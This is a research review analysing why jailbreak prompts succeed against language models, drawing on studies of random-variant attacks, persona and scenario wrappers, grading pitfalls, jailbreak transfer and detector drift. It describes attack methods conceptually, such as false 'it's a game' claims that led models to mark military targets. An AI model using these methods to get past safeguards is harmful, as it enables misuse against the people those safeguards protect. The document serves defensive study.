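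If a prompt works by suggesting a different speaker, its style should change the model's behaviour even without an instruction. The closest test is *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarises. Their attacks added text written in the style of the model's private reasoning, in one case citing an invented policy that allowed the request. Rewriting such text in another style while keeping its meaning cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%. The models seem to have identified the speaker more by style than by the markers in the chat template. However, the invented policy also gave the model a reason to answer, so the style made a false claim more effective rather than working alone. The attacks also imitated the model itself, not a rebellious character.

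Marks and colleagues describe a user who sent Claude Opus 4.5 only a programmer's placeholder, with no instruction. The model replied with many lines of computer code, apparently because the conversation now resembled part of a program. It had stopped responding as the assistant character, although the user hadn't asked for anything harmful.

The verse experiments count against a simple version of the view, in which verse works by calling up a poet who doesn't refuse. The attention patterns that Sorokoletova and colleagues studied predicted unsafe answers less well than they distinguished poems from prose. If the simple version were right, they should have done both about equally well.

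The view also predicts that wrappers in the same style will have similar internal effects, even if their instructions differ. Chua and colleagues compared jailbreaks by method, and Lu and colleagues compared roles, so neither comparison isolates style. A direct test would put the same requests inside several ornamental wrappers that share no instructions and measure how far each wrapper moves the model from the assistant character.

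The history of persona prompts fits the Waluigi effect especially poorly, because the effect implies that a better-trained assistant should be easier to turn into its opposite. By November 2023, most of the popular wrappers that Shen and colleagues tested had nearly stopped working on ChatGPT. Persona prompts in general still work, as shown by their high success rates on Lu and colleagues' three open models. Developers seem to have defended against the famous wordings better than against the technique.

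Many strange jailbreaks don't describe a character. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that computed nonsense strings seem to conflict with their account, since such a string is little evidence that the assistant has become more willing to help. They suggest that the string exploits a fault in the underlying model and forces the answer to open with agreement, after which the model continues as an assistant who has already agreed. They compare this to changing how a character in a story behaves by getting the story's author drunk. On this account, the persona explains the rest of the answer but not why the string works.

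A broader version of the view holds that the prompt changes the type of document, and not necessarily the speaker. This would also cover the stray character that made some models start a numbered list. But almost any change to a prompt makes it resemble some other type of document, so this version rules out very little unless someone predicts beforehand which types will weaken refusal.

### A rival account or another level of description

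For persona prompts, the character view is compatible with the view that the prompt separates recognising harm from refusing. A villain knows that a request is criminal and helps anyway, so a model continuing that villain's speech should have a high internal reading for harm and a low one for refusal. Chua and colleagues found this pattern with DAN. The character may explain why the prompt's particular wording produces these readings.

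Refusal may not be only a character trait. Marks and colleagues cite research that found a few features, under 1% in one study, that exist only after post-training and are often related to refusal. They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a document containing dangerous instructions, with no user or assistant in it, and the model always changed the subject. The assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, or training may have added something like a content filter that applies to every character. Changing the character wouldn't be enough to get past such a filter.

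Marks and colleagues also consider whether post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Such a mechanism might work poorly on text unlike its training examples. An unusual prompt could then call up the wrong character because of a gap in training, and the character view would partly depend on the first explanation.

An experiment could separate the accounts by holding a model close to its assistant character and measuring its harm and refusal readings during different jailbreaks. If a change of character causes the low refusal reading, that reading should recover for persona prompts but barely change for meaningless strings. Lu and colleagues tested their intervention on persona jailbreaks, so the comparison with meaningless strings still needs to be done.

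## The view that much of the strangeness is chance that survived

The character view doesn't easily explain why a row of symbols would help a jailbreak work. The fourth explanation can account for such prompts without assuming that the symbols have any effect. On this view, many people try many odd prompts, a few get an answer by luck, and they post the prompts that worked. Others then copy the whole prompt, including the useless decoration. If so, there is probably no special reason that a prompt with a particular border succeeded.

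### How luck can produce a convincing jailbreak

If each try has a probability $p$ of getting an answer, the probability of at least one success in $N$ independent tries is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N.$$

If each try has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 200 tries works is $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. The chance is the same if 200 people each try their own prompt once. Somebody will probably get an answer worth posting, and the rest will have nothing to post. In Gasmi and colleagues' 2025 test, 2.0% of attempts produced harmful content. At that rate, 35 tries would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success.

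Testing a prompt a few times before posting it helps less than one might expect. Suppose people write 1,000 variants that each truly work 5% of the time, and try each one three times. The chance that a given variant works at least twice is

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725,$$

so about seven of the 1,000 will do so. Their writers could honestly report that the prompt works most of the time. In the next 20 tries, each of the seven would work about once, and people might conclude that the developer had patched it. Pliny's advice to retry a failed jailbreak a few times would suit a prompt that had only ever worked occasionally.

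Decorative elements persist in the same way. If nine in ten of the prompts people try contain a divider, about nine in ten of the successful ones will too, even if the divider has no effect. Readers can't tell from the successes alone whether it helps, and hardly anyone posts their failures. People then upvote and copy the whole prompt, including the divider.

### How much luck there is in an answer

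This argument requires that models sometimes answer requests they normally refuse, for no visible reason. Small open models do this. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested models with 7 to 12 billion parameters at different temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly each token is chosen. Refusal decisions flipped between repeated runs 7.8% of the time at temperature 0 and 19.4% of the time at temperature 1.

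Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B with no jailbreak text added. None succeeded when sent once, but when each was sent 100 times, half got at least one harmful answer according to a grader that scored how specific and convincing each answer was, and about 42% did according to an informal check by hand. If every request had the same chance of success, a 0.7% chance per try would produce the 50% figure. Someone who had added a different strange pattern to each try might well have credited a chance success to the pattern used on that try.

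The best-known work on random variation tested larger commercial models that are now old. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took 159 harmful requests, made small random changes to the text of each one, and kept sending new variants until the model gave a harmful answer or they had tried 10,000. They checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% with up to 100 variants per request, and 78% with up to 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% with up to 10,000.

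The researchers found no meaningful relationship between the changes that worked and the content of the requests. The models also couldn't identify a difference between successful and failed variants when asked to describe them. When the researchers resent each successful variant 100 times, the variants worked 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone could therefore post a genuine screenshot of a jailbreak that fails more often than it works.

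But 46%, and even 15%, is too high if all variants are equally good, because at least 29% of the successes on the Claude, GPT and Gemini models took more than 100 variants. A typical variant must have had a much lower chance. On GPT-4o, trying 500 random variants of each request got answers to 56% of requests, 22 times the rate from sending the unchanged request 500 times. The method also worked at temperature 0, where answers vary very little.

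"Chance" can mean luck in which answer the model gives or luck in which variant a person tries. In the first case, the prompt has no special effect and will probably fail next time. In the second, the person has found a variant that does work better for that request on that model, though nobody could have predicted which variant would.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separated the two by collecting up to 300 answers to each of 100 random variants of a request, using open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. In Biroli's model, the chance that variant $a$ of request $b$ gets a harmful answer is

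$$p_{b,a} = e^{-\alpha_b - \eta_{b,a}/T},$$

with a maximum of 1. Here $\alpha_b$ is how well the model resists the request in general, $\eta_{b,a}$ is the extra resistance that a particular variant meets, and $T$ is the temperature. If $\alpha_b$ and $T$ are both 1, a fortunate variant with $\eta_{b,a} = 1$ works 14% of the time and an unfortunate one with $\eta_{b,a} = 4$ works 0.7% of the time.

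Biroli fitted a linear formula to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, before the model started to write, and it accounted for 69% of the variation between variants left out of the fitting. Luck in the answers alone couldn't be predicted this way, so much of the luck lies in the choice of variant. Most of these variants were made by adding random noise to the model's numerical version of the prompt, which a chatbot user can't do, but a check using prompts with altered characters showed the same structure.

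### Why success keeps rising with more tries

Hughes and colleagues also found that success rises with the number of tries in a regular way. If $\text{ASR}(N)$ is the attack success rate after $N$ variants per request, then approximately

$$-\log \text{ASR}(N) = aN^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model. This is a power law, and it implies slow but continuing gains over a very wide range of $N$. The researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 text variants and predicted the success rate at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average.

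The pattern is odd because progress on any single request should be much faster, with the chance that every try fails shrinking exponentially as the number of tries grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that single requests behave this way and showed that the power law comes from averaging over requests of very different difficulty.

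Suppose, for example, that one request succeeds on 10% of tries and another on 0.1%. After 50 tries, their chances of at least one success are 99.5% and 5%, an average of 52%. After 1,000 tries, the first has barely improved because it was already near 100%, but the second has reached 63%, which raises the average to 82%. With many requests of varying difficulty, some hard ones always have yet to succeed, so the average can keep rising. Llama 3 8B didn't follow the power law. Schaeffer and colleagues attributed this to every request having succeeded within the number of tries allowed, which left no very hard ones.

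Biroli disputes that the curve is a true power law, because the exponent $b$ kept changing as the number of variants grew. The dispute matters for forecasting what a determined attacker could do, but it doesn't affect the selection argument. Under either account, a large community will keep finding prompts that work even if each new prompt is no better than the last.

### Formatting that matters for no clear reason

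Random sensitivity to a prompt's form also appears in tasks that don't involve refusals. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) tried ten prompt formats on each of 53 ordinary classification tasks, changing the separators, spacing and capital letters but not the meaning. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, was 76 points.

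A format that helped one model often did not help another. When one model beat another by at least two points, changing the format put the other model ahead by at least two points about 14% of the time. A decorative pattern in a jailbreak prompt could therefore have a real effect on the model where someone first tried it but not on the next, while people kept copying it.

Later work has found the same sensitivity. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples in a prompt can shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the more capable model was less sensitive to format, but still sensitive.

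Some of this may come from grading. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the grading software could read the answer. A model might give the right answer in every format but, in some formats, write it in a way the software can't read.

These experiments measured accuracy on harmless tasks, so they support the chance view only by analogy. Lin and colleagues' experiment is the closest to jailbreaks, because one stray character after the chat template changed whether some models refused. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variants and found that the better-performing ones also gave less variable results and tended to contain specialist terms and explicit instructions. If jailbreaks are similar, a wrapper's instructions probably contribute more to its reliability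 than its decorative border does.

### Successes that were never successes

The argument so far depends on posted successes being real. A screenshot of a model starting to answer doesn't show that a jailbreak worked, and many early research papers didn't show it either. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a published result in which translating requests into a less common language worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The published example was cut short just as the model seemed to be giving dangerous instructions. When they read complete answers, they found them mostly empty or incoherent, with nothing a criminal could use.

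They designed a grader that gives credit only for useful content:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}.$$

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A vague, implausible answer scores 0, the same as a refusal. The researchers compared this and other graders with five people's judgements of 1,361 answers. Grading answers by searching for refusal phrases, as many earlier papers had done, overstated success by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale. The new grader's average error was close to zero.

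The researchers then tried 37 jailbreaks on 313 harmful requests. On GPT-4o, only two averaged above 0.5, and the best averaged 0.74. Both used another language model to rewrite or argue for each request in readable prose. But when the researchers kept the best of the 37 answers for each request, the average rose to 0.95. Someone who tries many jailbreaks on each request and reports whichever one worked can therefore truthfully say that nearly every request succeeds, even though no single jailbreak does nearly as well.

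Keeping the best of many answers also magnifies a grader's mistakes, because one false alarm among 100 answers is enough to count a failed attack as a success. Biroli had people check answers from one small model that two automated graders had flagged as harmful. They agreed with 79% of one grader's flags and only 14% of the other's. Nguyen and colleagues found that translated requests succeeded 96.0% of the time when graded by a search for refusal phrases, but only 2.7% of the time when a grader applied Souly and colleagues' criteria. Of the 50 answers they inspected from one model, 31 were just translations of the request back into English.

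So many of the prompts that people believed in by 2024 had probably never produced anything useful. A casual jailbreaker has little way of knowing whether a prompt worked, since checking a recipe for a dangerous chemical takes expertise and possibly a laboratory.

### What a jailbreak does to the quality of an answer

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks also make models less capable. They gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions wrapped in each of the 37 jailbreaks, and found that the jailbreaks that most reduced refusals also tended to lower its score.

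Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more exactly. They made models refuse questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, either by instruction or by extra training. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and marked the answers that got through. If $B$ is the original model's accuracy and $J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax is

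$$\frac{B - J}{B}.$$

The worst jailbreak removed as much as 92% of a model's accuracy on school mathematics, while others barely reduced it. Jailbreaks with similar success rates could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, so one that reliably avoids refusals may still make the model's answers much worse. Larger models did not lose less accuracy, at least among three Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

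In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic reported a different trend in newer models. They collected 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, professional testers and published research. Nineteen hid the text in a code. The other nine included role play, imitation of system messages, computed strings and one of Pliny's wrappers. Each was a fixed template or encoding that the researchers could apply to any question.

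The researchers applied every jailbreak to harmless multiple-choice questions from five science tests and ran them on five Claude models. They also ran the most capable model, Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort. A serious attacker would look for the best way to phrase a question, so they tried ten prompting strategies, such as decoding the text first or eliminating wrong options, and kept the highest score for each combination of model, test and jailbreak. They did the same for questions with no jailbreak to keep the comparison fair.

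On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy and Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests, one of difficult science problems and one that mostly requires recalling biology.

| Model | Science problems, normal | Science problems, jailbroken | Biology recall, normal | Biology recall, jailbroken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
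| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 | 39.1 | 82.2 | 55.1 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 | 56.6 | 86.4 | 77.8 |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 88.5 | 82.4 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 | 70.9 | 88.7 | 83.5 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 92.4 | 87.3 | 89.9 | 87.8 |

Much of the improvement came from decoding, since Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the prompt tended to do more damage (rank correlation 0.69), but once the researchers controlled for length, they detected no effect from how unusual the text was.

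The loss persists on some tests. Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about a quarter of its accuracy on a test of planning laboratory work with DNA. In a preliminary test of longer biology tasks, where the model used tools and delegated work to copies of itself, nine jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Some of that drop came from making the model work in code throughout.

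The Llama and Claude results may differ because they come from different kinds of jailbreaks. Several of the jailbreaks that reduced performance most in Nikolić and colleagues' tests had another model rewrite the prompt, which can lose or confuse information that even a more capable model can't recover. A fixed code keeps all the information, so a more capable model can recover more of it.

The Anthropic study measured how well models answer inside a wrapper, separately from whether the wrapper gets past any safeguards. Most of the 28 wrappers did not get past the company's current classifiers, although one automated attack did with almost no loss of accuracy. For the chance view, the result mainly changes how to interpret a posted success. An answer that a weak model gave through an elaborate code in 2023 was quite likely to be rubbish, but a leading model's answer through the same code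 today is probably close to what it would normally write.

### Where chance runs out

Luck can explain a jailbreak that worked once, on one request, but not a wrapper that keeps working on unrelated requests. Suppose a wrapper has no effect, and a model answers each of 20 forbidden requests 5% of the time anyway. The chance that it answers at least 15 of them is about 4 in 10 quadrillion. Even if people tried a billion such wrappers, the chance that any of them would reach 15 is less than one in a million.

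Yet wrappers like this exist. They include the best one in Shen and colleagues' collection and the hundreds of universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI reported for Grok 4.5. Some also work on several models, as one persona did on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

The calculation assumes that the model would refuse nearly all the requests without the wrapper, which isn't always true. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Vicuna 7B answered 24% of plain requests when graded by Souly and colleagues' criteria, though only 4% when graded by another grader. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the plain requests as many times as the jailbroken ones, so that extra tries can't explain the difference.

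The results of random search are partly predictable. Hughes and colleagues ranked their requests by how many variants each one took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. A request that was hard to get past one company's model tended to be hard to get past another's. They also put a long block of example conversations in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Alone, this block got answers to only 6.3% of requests, but combining it with random changes reduced the number of variants needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274. So a jailbreak can have one part with a weak but real effect and another that worked only by chance.

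A more realistic version of the selection argument allows some wrappers to work better than others. Suppose that of 1,000 wrappers, 990 work 5% of the time and ten work half the time. After three tries each, about seven of the weak ones and five of the strong ones will have succeeded at least twice. If people then give those twelve three more tries each, two or three of the strong wrappers will again succeed at least twice, and almost certainly none of the weak ones will. Wide use on new requests is a fairly good filter, so a wrapper that has been popular for months on the same model probably has a real effect.

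But the filter works on whole wrappers. If an effective wrapper has a border that does nothing, the border passes every test along with it, no matter how many people run the prompt or how carefully they count the successes.

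## Which parts of a strange prompt change the outcome

Finding out whether a decorative border has any effect requires testing the prompt's parts separately, and the four explanations predict different results. If the border survived by chance, removing it should make no difference. If it works because safety training never covered such text, or because it suggests a rebellious speaker, removing it should bring refusals back. The view that a prompt separates recognising harm from refusing predicts only that any effective part will weaken refusal while the model still recognises the harm. It doesn't predict whether the border is one of those parts.

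### How a component test works

The simplest test keeps the request fixed and compares two prompts that differ in one component. Let $H(A)$ be the share of forbidden requests that get a harmful answer when the wrapper contains the set of components $A$. The effect of adding a component $c$ is

$$\Delta_c(A) = H(A \cup \{c\}) - H(A).$$

The effect of one component depends on which others are in the prompt. A border might do nothing around a plain request but help when the prompt also contains a persona, so it needs testing in both settings. Three components make eight combinations and ten make 1,024, which is one reason few people test long prompts this way.

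A model's answers to the same prompt vary by chance, so each version of the prompt has to be run many times. A good test also puts harmless requests inside the same wrapper. If the wrapper makes those answers worse too, it is doing more than weakening refusal.

In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared several prompt components on GPT-4o and three other models, in English and Chinese, and found that the same component worked best on all four. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* made comparisons with a similar aim and showed that a prompt's form alone affects the outcome.

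### Four roleplay wrappers in pieces

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran a more detailed test in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four wrappers in ordinary English that presented a harmful request as part of a threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case study. Each wrapper had a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions on the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

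The researchers tried all eight combinations of these parts on 457 harmful requests, using Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 14B. A language model graded each answer as a refusal, a harmful answer or neither. The table shows the averages for the first three models.

| Parts around the request | Refused | Harmful answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
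| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

Each part has little effect alone. When the three parts are tested separately, their increases in harmful answers add up to about 22 percentage points, but the complete wrapper adds 66. Someone who tested each part on a plain request would conclude that roleplay hardly works.

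Across all four models, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful answers by 38.4 points. Adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised them by 53.7 points. Adding the persona to both raised them by only 12.4 points.

That small average combines opposite effects in different models. In a separate run with two of the wrappers and 258 requests, adding the persona raised Gemma's rate of harmful answers by 10 to 14 points but lowered the rate in both Qwen models by 4 to 12 points. The Qwen models had answered at least 92% of requests without the persona, so it could have raised their rates by at most 8 points. The complete wrapper still worked more than 80% of the time on both, so someone who tested only that version would have had no reason to drop the persona.

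The grades are less certain than the reported precision implies. The grader marked 9,302 of its 58,496 judgements as uncertain, and the researchers did not have people check a representative sample. They calculated that if every uncertain judgement and every answer graded "neither" went the least favourable way, the scenario would still add at least 9.9 points and the closing instructions at least 17.9, but the persona's effect could be negative.

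The researchers also put the harmless requests inside the scenario and closing instructions of the security exercise. Of Llama's answers, 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and about 31% contained harmful material, although almost none of the requests had asked for any. The scenario and instructions mention attacks, so in some of the harmful answers in the main experiment, Llama may have been responding to them more than to the request inside.

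Chowdhury and colleagues also collected only one answer to each prompt, with random sampling turned off. The averages are fairly stable because they cover hundreds of requests, but the experiment can't show how often the same prompt would work if someone sent it repeatedly.

### What the parts change inside a model

For every harmful request, the researchers wrote a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. They subtracted the average internal state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones, much as other researchers had computed the refusal direction. If $r$ is this difference without a wrapper and $\delta$ is the difference with one, the share that survives is roughly

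$$\rho = \frac{\langle \delta, r \rangle}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

A value of 1 means the difference along the original direction is as strong with the wrapper as without it, and a value near 0 means hardly any of it remains.

On one of the two sets of requests, when a wrapper turned refusals into answers in Llama, Gemma and Qwen 2.5, $\rho$ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request tokens but 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the answer. When the models still refused despite the wrapper, $\rho$ at those template tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. The other set of requests gave the same pattern. The models therefore seem to keep the distinction between harmful and harmless requests but use it less when they start to answer.

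Part of this result is expected because the models process text from left to right. Closing instructions placed after a request can't change the internal states at the request, so a high value there is unsurprising for that component. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge this and say their measurements don't isolate a failure to pass information along.

Their interventions are stronger evidence. They took prompts with a scenario and closing instructions, and shifted the model's internal states at the template tokens towards the average for prompts without the scenario. This cut the rate of harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model. Doing the same for the closing instructions cut the rate by 11 to 35 points. The prompt text stayed the same, so these internal states influence whether the model answers.

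However, the scenario edit also raised refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma. It made the models more likely to refuse in general and did not restore a specific response to harm.

In Llama, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads in one layer. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful answers by 56 points, and doing the same to random groups of heads didn't reproduce this drop. The researchers then tested whether the three heads respond to the difference between acting out an activity and analysing it. The results changed even between two wordings of the same instruction, so the test didn't establish what the heads respond to.

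### Calling it a game

All of these models are small, but a November 2026 test shows that one plain claim can have a very large effect on leading models. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, asked models to mark military targets in images. The researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, civilians and ambulances, and saved frames from almost 200 viewpoints to imitate drone footage. They also used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex.

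About half the models marked targets when simply asked, and nearly all did when the researchers told them it was for a game, according to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026). GPT-6 Astra marked at least one target in 6% of its responses to the drone images without the game claim and in 92% with it. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* also reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5's rate rose from 36% to 82%.

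The claim mattered much less for models that already complied without it. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab in 22 of 32 trials without the claim and 23 of 32 with it. A component can look ineffective only because the model tested rarely refuses.

This statement was false but would have made the task harmless if true, so it resembles a false claim to be a toxicologist more than a row of symbols. One refusal from Opus 5.5 suggests that the model considered whether the harm was real. *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (CNews, 2026) reports that the model replied that the pictures were too realistic to rule out real use, even if this was a game. When the researchers made the pictures themselves look like a computer game, the model's refusal rate in one test fell from about 90% to 20%.

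The 6% and 92% figures count responses that marked at least one target, sensible or not. Without the claim, OpenAI's models often returned an empty list, which is harder to interpret than an open refusal. But Vals AI never saw a classifier block a response, so the change came from the models themselves.

A claim as short as this one could also do most of the work inside a long, ornate wrapper.

### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

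A wrapper that works only because of a quirk in one model should usually fail on others. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested when jailbreaks carry over between 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers from each model to each of the 10,329 resulting prompts.

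The researchers measured a prompt's strength on one model by its average score over ten answers. They counted it as a success on another model if the best of ten answers scored at least 0.5 out of 1. To compare models, they used 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others whose internal states were closest to it in each model. If two models share 50 of those neighbours for every prompt, each pair of lists contains 150 different prompts, so the models' similarity is $50/150$, or about 0.33.

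The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, but no highly similar pair shared only a few. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers tested whether similarity causes transfer by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless prompts. The training data also included the imitator's own refusals, but none of the other model's answers to harmful requests or jailbreaks. The two models' internal states became more alike, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitator then worked better on the model it had copied.

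Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, not just gaps in safety training. The experiment makes it unlikely that jailbreaks transfer only because developers use similar safety data. But a model that imitates another may also learn to understand the same forms of text. If its refusals don't extend to those forms, the two models could end up with similar gaps. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out training gaps as the explanation.

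### How the four views fare

The best-supported view in these tests is that the model still recognises harm but the prompt stops it from refusing. Roleplay preserved much of the difference between the model's internal states for harmful and harmless requests, and editing the states just before the answer restored refusals. But the wrappers were in plain English, so the same weakness can appear without a strange prompt. The view may not apply to the game claim at all, since a model that believed the claim would recognise little harm in the request.

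The training-gap view is harder to reconcile with these results. Briefings and case studies are familiar kinds of text, and each part of the wrappers left most refusals in place when used alone. Supporters can again say that safety training didn't cover the combination, but their view gave no reason to expect closing instructions to matter more than a persona. The idea of competing objectives from *Jailbroken* fits that result better.

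The persona's small effect is some evidence against the character view. If the described character were the main reason the prompt worked, the persona should have been the most important part. But the persona did add 31 points when the wrapper otherwise contained only a scenario, and the scenario and closing instructions may also suggest who is speaking. The personas were also respectable professionals, so the experiment provides little evidence about rebellious characters.

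The transfer results are further evidence that luck alone doesn't explain why these prompts work, since a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. The evidence also supports the milder claim that successful wrappers contain useless parts. On the Qwen models, the persona made the wrapper less effective, though the wrapper still worked most of the time.

### The missing test of ornament

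None of this tests dividers, altered spelling or invented commands like those in Pliny's prompts. Controlled tests of these features on current leading models are scarce. Zhu and colleagues included one of Pliny's wrappers in their Anthropic study, but they tested it as a whole and measured the quality of the answers.

A small project called Failure First has tested Pliny's library more directly, by putting the same question, how to pick a lock, inside each of 149 prompts extracted from it. On random samples of 30 prompts, DeepSeek v3.2 gave at least a partial answer 73% of the time and a full answer 30% of the time. For Nemotron-3-Super, the figures were 63% and 50%.

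Prompts that used a divider and asked the model to reverse its own refusal did best, with at least partial answers in 88% of 16 trials. The divider may not be the reason, because those prompts also told the model to produce a second, opposite answer, and a plain line might have separated the two answers just as well. The project doesn't report how often the models answered the question without a wrapper, and many models would explain lock picking anyway. It also didn't test the prompts with any parts removed, so its suggestion that much of the company-specific framing is decorative is a guess.

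A better experiment would start with several ornate wrappers that reliably work on a current model and test them on requests that weren't used to choose them. It would keep the instructions and persona the same and compare each original with versions that delete the ornament, replace it with plain text of the same length, or replace it with newly invented ornament that is equally unusual. If deleting the ornament reduced success but replacing it with plain text did not, the ornament would matter only because it adds length or separates parts of the prompt.

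Otherwise, the views predict the following.

| Why the ornament is there | Ornament removed | New ornament instead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training hasn't covered it | Success falls | Success stays high |
| The model learned it as a cue for a rebel | Success falls | Success falls |
| It survived by chance | No change | No change |

A broader version of the character view holds that any ritual-looking text suggests a rebel, so it predicts that the new ornament works too. To distinguish this explanation from a training gap, the experiment would need another version with equally unusual text in a sober style, such as oddly formatted financial accounts. If the suggested character matters, only the ritual version should work.

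Testing the view that a model represents harm and refusal separately requires measurements from inside the model. If this view is right, adding a strange pattern that reduces refusals should weaken the internal signal for refusal while the signal for harm stays high. Developers could measure this on their own models, and outsiders could measure it on open ones.

The experiment would also need far more answers than jailbreakers normally collect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

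$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent answers. If removing the ornament cut success from 50% to 30%, 90 answers per version would be enough. A fall from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560. The answers should come from many different requests, because repeated answers to one request tend to agree.

Graders should not see the wrapper, and they should score useful content as well as refusals. The experiment should also test every version with harmless requests. If a safeguard classifier is running, the experiment should record its blocks separately from the model's refusals.

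## Why detectors built on known prompts miss new ones

A developer can block a strange prompt without knowing why it works. To do this, developers usually collect known jailbreaks and harmless prompts, then train a detector to tell them apart. The detector tends to do very well on prompts that resemble its training examples and much worse after a distribution shift, when new prompts differ from those examples.

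A detector's false negative rate is the share of jailbreaks it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it blocks. Most detectors score each prompt and block those that score above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless prompts, so judging a detector requires both rates.

### How one detector aged over nine months

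Piet and colleagues measured the effect of distribution shift using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

The jailbreaks are partly simulated. About 3,000 of them use just 76 wrappers from JailbreakChat. For each day, the researchers drew ten wrappers at random, sometimes favouring those with the most votes, as a novice might, and sometimes those gaining votes fastest, as an experienced user might. They put a different harmful request in each copy so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising requests. The other 900 or so came from Shen and colleagues' collection. The researchers relabelled these by hand because many entries marked as jailbreaks were long role-play stories that served only one purpose.

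The researchers trained a detector, based on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. With the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. At a false positive rate of 1%, it missed 2.5% of jailbreaks in the last month. PromptGuard, a ready-made detector from Meta, missed 13.1% over the whole period at the same 1% false positive rate.

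Retraining solved most of the problem. Each week, the current detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained a new version on all the data so far, treating those labels as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the average false negative rate over the whole period from 4% to 0.3%, and using human labels instead did no better.

This success is surprising, because a detector trained on its own labels also learns from the wrong ones and could easily get worse. Piet and colleagues attribute it to how slowly jailbreaks changed. A new wrapper usually resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to label it correctly, and the next version of the detector then learned from that label.

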